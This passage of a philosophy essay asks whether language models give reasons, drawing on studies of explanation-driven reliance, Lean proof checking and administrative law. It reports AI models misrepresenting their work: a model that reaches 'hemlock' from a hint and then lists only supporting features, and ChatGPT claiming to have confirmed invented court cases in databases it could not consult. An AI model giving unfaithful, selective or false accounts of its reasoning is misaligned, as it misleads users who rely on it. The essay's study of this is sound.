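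He seems right about complexity, since brains are complex too and we still hold people to their reasons. It is harder to say what a system has to do to count as playing the game. If it only has to make the right moves, such as citing relevant evidence and dropping a claim when the evidence fails, then the test with the plant could show that a model plays the game, at least with claims of that kind.

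Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, denies that the right moves are enough, and so does the paper he is discussing. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To give reasons, a speaker must follow norms about what supports what, and not merely behave in a way that fits them.
2. Training teaches a language model statistical patterns in how people use words, and further training on human feedback doesn't change this.
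3. So a language model's behaviour fits the norms, but the model doesn't follow them.

The first premise rightly distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to it. A river can run where a treaty says the border should be without obeying the treaty. Sambrotta concludes that chatbots only simulate assertion. He suggests calling their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but have no speaker who takes on the usual commitments.

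The second premise is easier to doubt, because it comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Claude learned to add, and a model might learn to keep track of which claims support which. Sambrotta could say that this would just be a more complicated pattern. But if no behaviour could ever be evidence that a model follows the norms, he needs some other way to tell that Dana does.

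Sambrotta answers that people learn to give reasons from others who treat them as answerable. A teacher who corrects a child treats him as having committed himself to something and expects him to put it right. Users often treat chatbots like this too, so Sambrotta has to explain why that isn't enough. He could rightly point out that blaming a printer for a paper jam doesn't make it answerable. But a printer also can't withdraw a claim when someone shows that the reason for it was false. If that is part of why we don't hold printers answerable, then behaviour matters to whether something is answerable.

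*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the difference is that a model only proposes moves in the game, while people judge what those moves are worth. Yet a user can ask a model whether her own argument still works after one of its premises has failed, and the model may correctly tell her that it doesn't. Someone who thinks models merely simulate giving reasons will presumably say they merely simulate judging them too, but that claim needs its own argument.

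Muhammad faces a related difficulty when he considers the objection that many people would do no better than Claude in his test. He replies that people belong to a practice in which others can hold them to what they said, and he quotes Brandom's remark that no pattern of moves by a single individual could be enough. If that is right, Claude could have plainly retracted C2 and still not have counted as giving reasons. Passing the test could then never establish that a model gives reasons, although failing it could still be evidence that the model does not.

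Anyone who grants that a model can make assertions has already set Sambrotta's conclusion aside, but his distinction is still useful for designing tests. A model might learn the very simple pattern of saying "I withdraw that" after every correction. It is much harder to explain by such a pattern why a model would withdraw a claim when its support was gone and keep it when enough support remained.

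### Explaining why a reason counts

A similar dispute concerns "explainable AI", a family of methods for explaining the outputs of systems too complicated to inspect. Peters (2022) describes one of these methods, LIME, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. For a system that diagnoses illnesses, it might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu".

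This looks like a doctor's list of reasons, and some philosophers treat it as one. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that people can understand, even if they are incomplete and don't match how the network computes its answers. According to Peters, he thinks such explanations are good enough if we can use them to predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as we can predict people from their explanations. Schmidt, Baum and their co-authors argue that a person who makes a decision with a system's advice can be responsible for that decision only if she has an explanation of the advice, and that reasons are especially suitable as explanations. For instance, a doctor who suspects food poisoning could weigh the system's reasons against her own.

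Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that these methods don't provide reasons on either of the main views of what it is to explain a decision by reasons:

- On causal and dispositional views, the explanation cites states of the decision-maker that led to the decision. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of what she does, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box system could amount to that.
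- On interpretative views, the explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective. The decision-maker must then have recognisable beliefs and concerns, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative questions about the decision accurately.

A normative question is about why something should count. For example, a doctor might ask why a lack of fatigue should point to flu, which usually makes people tired. LIME can show that this detail affected the output, but not why it should have. Zerilli could reply that this information still helps the doctor predict what the system will do. But knowing that a system will keep making a strange inference doesn't make the inference any better. Graff would call what LIME provides a causal explanation, and he worries that people will rely on the system too much if we describe such an explanation as giving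 the system's reasons.

Language models are in a better position than LIME because they can explain why a feature counts as evidence. If the user asks why purple blotches should count in favour of hemlock, the model can say that similar plants don't usually have them. Graff could object that this answer has to be accurate about the model, whereas it would be equally good botany if Socrates had made the identification. The best reply is probably that if the model goes on to treat the blotches as evidence, and gives up "hemlock" when that evidence is removed, then its answer accurately describes why it now stands by the claim. This leaves open whether a model has anything like concerns, which Graff also requires on the interpretative view.

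Replying to a close relative of the parity argument, Peters says that after people give reasons, they often regulate themselves so that their thoughts and actions fit what they said. He claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than AI systems. A system explained by LIME can't adjust in this way at all, because LIME's explanation is never fed back to it.

A language model's explanation becomes part of its next input. When the user takes back what she said about the stem, the model's sentence about the blotches is still in the conversation. The input therefore contains all the information needed to determine that the stated reason no longer holds, although Park and colleagues' results suggest that the model may then overcorrect and abandon an answer that the leaves alone would justify.

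## What the hearer may rely on once reasons are given

The user with the plant can find out whether the model keeps to its reason, but she asked because she walks a dog past that ditch and wants to know whether the plant is poisonous. The more of the support for "hemlock" she can check without relying on the model, the more the model's reasons help her.

A claim is checkable for a hearer if she can confirm its support herself, by following a proof, redoing a calculation or opening a source. It is judgement-based if its support includes an assessment she has to take from the speaker, such as a diagnosis, a weighing of mixed evidence or the speaker's report about itself. Many replies contain both kinds of claim. The user can look up whether hemlock has a blotched stem, but if the plant's leaves look more like wild carrot's, she may need someone else to judge which feature matters more. A botanist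 could judge that for himself, so the same claim can be checkable for one hearer and not for another.

If a hearer can check a claim, it hardly matters how the speaker arrived at the reasons given for it. For example, the carrying method shows that 36 + 59 is 95 whether or not the model used that method to get its answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest examples come from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by one of its models. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean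 code.

If the Lean code proves a theorem, nobody needs to know how the model found the proof. It might have guessed the theorem and worked backwards, as Claude did with the hinted answer, and the proof would be just as good. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the paper's claim. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

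A mismatch can also involve a true statement. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code did more. A reader who assumed the code covered the conjecture would be relying on a check that nobody had made.

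Checking a proof can also take more computing power than most people have. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the post's author didn't have enough memory to compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Most people who believe such a result are therefore trusting whoever ran the check. That is still better than trusting the model, since anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check.

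### What good-sounding reasons are worth

For judgement-based claims, the hearer has to decide how much the reasons should change her mind. Something is evidence for an answer if it is more likely to occur when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

LR = P(evidence | answer right) / P(evidence | answer wrong)

To update a probability, we turn it into odds and multiply by this ratio:

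new odds = old odds × LR

Suppose the user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the plant is hemlock, which gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The model then gives a good-sounding reason. If it would have given an equally good-sounding reason for "hemlock" had the plant been wild carrot, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 and the probability stays at 0.6.

She then opens a field guide and confirms that blotches like those she saw are four times as common on hemlock as on the plants she might confuse with it. If her 0.6 didn't already account for the blotches, the odds rise to 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the probability to 6/7, or about 0.86. The model helped by telling her what to look up, but the evidence came from the plant and the field guide.

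Models can argue plausibly for incompatible answers, so a ratio close to 1 is a realistic worry. An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how close. The researchers wrote factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. People who saw one of these explanations rated how well it justified the answer. The average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

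A hearer would have learned almost nothing from how convincing these explanations sounded, but could have learned a little by checking them for contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. In this small sample, right answers were 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, times as likely as wrong ones to have an explanation without a contradiction, so finding none would raise the probability that an answer is right from 0.6 to 0.67.

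### True reasons that mislead

Even reasons that the user has verified can mislead her if the model chose them to fit its answer. Suppose the plant has six relevant features. Three are each twice as common on hemlock as on wild carrot, and three are each twice as common on wild carrot. If the features are independent, they cancel out:

2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1

The probability should stay at 0.6. But if the model lists only the three features that favour hemlock, and the user checks them and multiplies, she gets odds of 1.5 × 8 = 12 and a probability of 0.92, even though all the information the model gave her was true.

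Where reasons come from matters when they support a judgement, because the force of a list of evidence depends on whether the speaker would have mentioned evidence on the other side. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, since nothing it leaves out can make its conclusion false if its premises are true. If the model said "hemlock" because of Socrates and then looked for matching features, the user should give its list less weight than one from a botanist who had examined the whole plant.

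*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people deliberately flawed reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest flaw for them to detect. People who missed a flaw trusted the model nearly as much as when the reasoning was sound.

*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how it reasoned. This is good advice for a proof, but for a judgement it works only if the hearer also gets the opposing arguments. The paper does suggest that models present evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let the doctor decide.

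Even an accurate account of how the model reasoned wouldn't be enough to justify its assertion. If the model accurately reports that it based its answer on a plant's stem, the user can better predict what it will say about similar plants, which is the benefit that Hong and Roth measured. But she still has to find out whether stems are a good guide.

### Whether reasons help people catch mistakes

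Perhaps hearers can tell good reasons from bad ones better than this suggests. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses a simple model to show how much that would help. A chatbot's statements are true with probability a, and a hearer correctly accepts true ones and ignores false ones with probability b. The probability that a statement she accepts is true is then

P(true | accepted) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

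If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, this comes to about 0.93, so a careful hearer can get fairly reliable beliefs from an unreliable chatbot. But if b is 0.5, she is only guessing, and the result is 0.6, the same as a. Iizuka leaves the question of how good people's filters are to experiments.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates the model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants couldn't easily check these answers. Each person judged eight, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the answers. The last column shows the likelihood ratio of a person's acceptance, which is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate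 for wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Reasons for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Reasons for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

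Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact reasons are persuasive but not informative. Their results are slightly more favourable than that. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8. Accepted answers were most often wrong when people saw no explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with one-sided reasons).

But all the ratios are far below 4. If 60% of a model's answers were right, the answers people accepted would be right about 63% of the time without an explanation, 66% with one-sided reasons, and 68% with reasons on both sides. The groups were small, so the order of the conditions could easily change in another experiment. An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that when a model's own guess was wrong, people were more accurate if they had seen its arguments for both answers.

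The participants also rated whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided reasons helpful 83.0% of the time and the full reasoning trace only 56.5%. Yet the one-sided reasons came from DeepSeek V3, a model that had produced none of the answers.

Results from other experiments differ on how much explanations help, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the research on explanations and reliance conflicting. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had got right. When the researchers added an explanation to the model's answer, agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones.

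Links to sources did better. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. We would expect this if sources let people check the answers, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

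In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which they could not check against the profile, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but no style of explanation made them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came when the model was wrong.

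Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 chosen so that 60% were right. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answers still answered correctly 27.5% of the time. With the model's explanations, this rose to 47.5%. Agreement with right answers also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the model's 60%.

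Explanations gave no such benefit on visual puzzles where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer. When they then saw an explanation, accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%), but they became more confident.

Having all the evidence on the page isn't enough to make an explanation helpful. A visual puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, just as a logic question contains everything needed to test each step of an argument about it. But people may find it harder to compare a verbal explanation with a picture. Cohen and colleagues also used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain the visual puzzles, and its explanations may have been worse.

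Hearers can also learn from a model's past mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people became harder to persuade when feedback showed that a model's answers to science questions were wrong. But after four errors in a row, the model still persuaded them 61% of the time.

Models newer than most of these make fewer mistakes, so the hearer can think an assertion more likely to be true before hearing any reasons for it. But their reasons may not be any better at revealing the mistakes that remain.

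### Passing the challenge back to the model

Suppose the user tells a friend that the plant is hemlock, and the friend asks how she knows. The user can't weigh the evidence herself, so she answers that a chatbot identified it. If models make assertions, then under Shapiro's formula she may defer to the chatbot as she would to a person, unless something defeats that entitlement.

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people say and no independent model of the world. This seems too strong, since Claude's features for estimating a sum and finding its last digit represent numbers, not just how people talk about them. A model that proves a new theorem has also got something right about mathematics.

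Magnus has a better argument, which is about style. People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, so a person's expert prose is some evidence of expertise. But chatbots can write like experts on subjects they get wrong, so the ratio described above is much closer to 1 when a chatbot sounds like an expert than when a person does.

He also describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Before the fine, one lawyer had tried to confirm with ChatGPT that the cases existed. It answered that a second check had turned them up in legal databases, which it could not consult. The lawyer had passed the challenge back to the model and received another assertion, when he could have looked for the cases himself.

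Deferral is useful when it leads to someone who has a warrant and will answer for it. When Dana defers to the traffic police, her colleague can ring them, and they should know why they closed the bridge. The user's friend can question the chatbot too, but a new conversation may not contain the original answer or the trace that led to it. The chatbot may now say that the plant is wild carrot.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can reliably pass on information but lack reflective justification for it, because other people established the basis for that information beforehand. If so, the user should try to defer to those people. If the model links to a botanical garden's page on hemlock that supports what it said, she can refer her friend to the botanists. Hila's description fits familiar facts about plants better than it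 fits a new theorem, which nobody had proved beforehand.

The user could instead treat the model as an instrument. If she knows it correctly identified 95 of 100 local plants in a test, she can use its answer as evidence, as Wanderer says a hearer can with an expert's word. But she is then still responsible for justifying the claim. Her friend can ask whether the test included plants like this one, and whether the company has changed the model since. As Magnus points out, a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version, so one overall percentage wouldn't be enough.

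### Judging a decision by its original reasons

American courts judge a government agency's order only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, saying that principles established by the courts required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those principles. The Commission also defended the order by appealing to its own experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

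The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had decided to end a programme that protected from deportation people who came to the United States as children, because it considered the programme unlawful. The next year, a new Secretary defended the decision and added policy reasons. According to the Court, she could either explain the original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. She had chosen to stand by the old decision, so her new reasons didn't count. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule should exclude reasons that lawyers invent during a lawsuit, not an agency's own later explanation.

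The rule exists partly because Congress has given certain judgements to agencies rather than courts. If a court upheld an order for reasons the agency had never adopted, the court would be making the agency's decision for it. In *Chenery*, the Court contrasted this with an appeal from a lower court, whose legally correct ruling can stand even if the judge gave the wrong reason. The Court in *Regents* added that the rule lets the public respond to an agency's reasons at the right time, and gives people confidence that those reasons aren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit.

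This suggests that if the model offers a new reason for "hemlock", the user can reasonably treat that judgement as a fresh decision, like Ana's claim after she had checked the museum's website.

The comparison fails in other respects. Congress can authorise an agency to settle a question of policy, but whether a plant is hemlock doesn't depend on anyone's authority, so a botanist who finds a better reason can confirm the model's answer without taking over anyone's role. The rule also binds agencies to the reasons they stated, which may not be their real ones. Courts seldom investigate officials' real reasons, although in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. Deciding afresh takes an agency time and exposes it to new objections, which discourages careless first decisions, whereas a model can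 decide afresh in seconds.

The user can easily get a fresh decision by starting a new conversation, describing the plant without mentioning Socrates or the first answer, and asking for the features that count for and against each likely plant. If the answer is "hemlock" again, Socrates can't be the reason this time, though both answers could come from the same mistake learned in training. She may not need a second answer. If her dog eats whatever it finds, a 0.6 probability of hemlock is reason enough to keep the dog on the lead.
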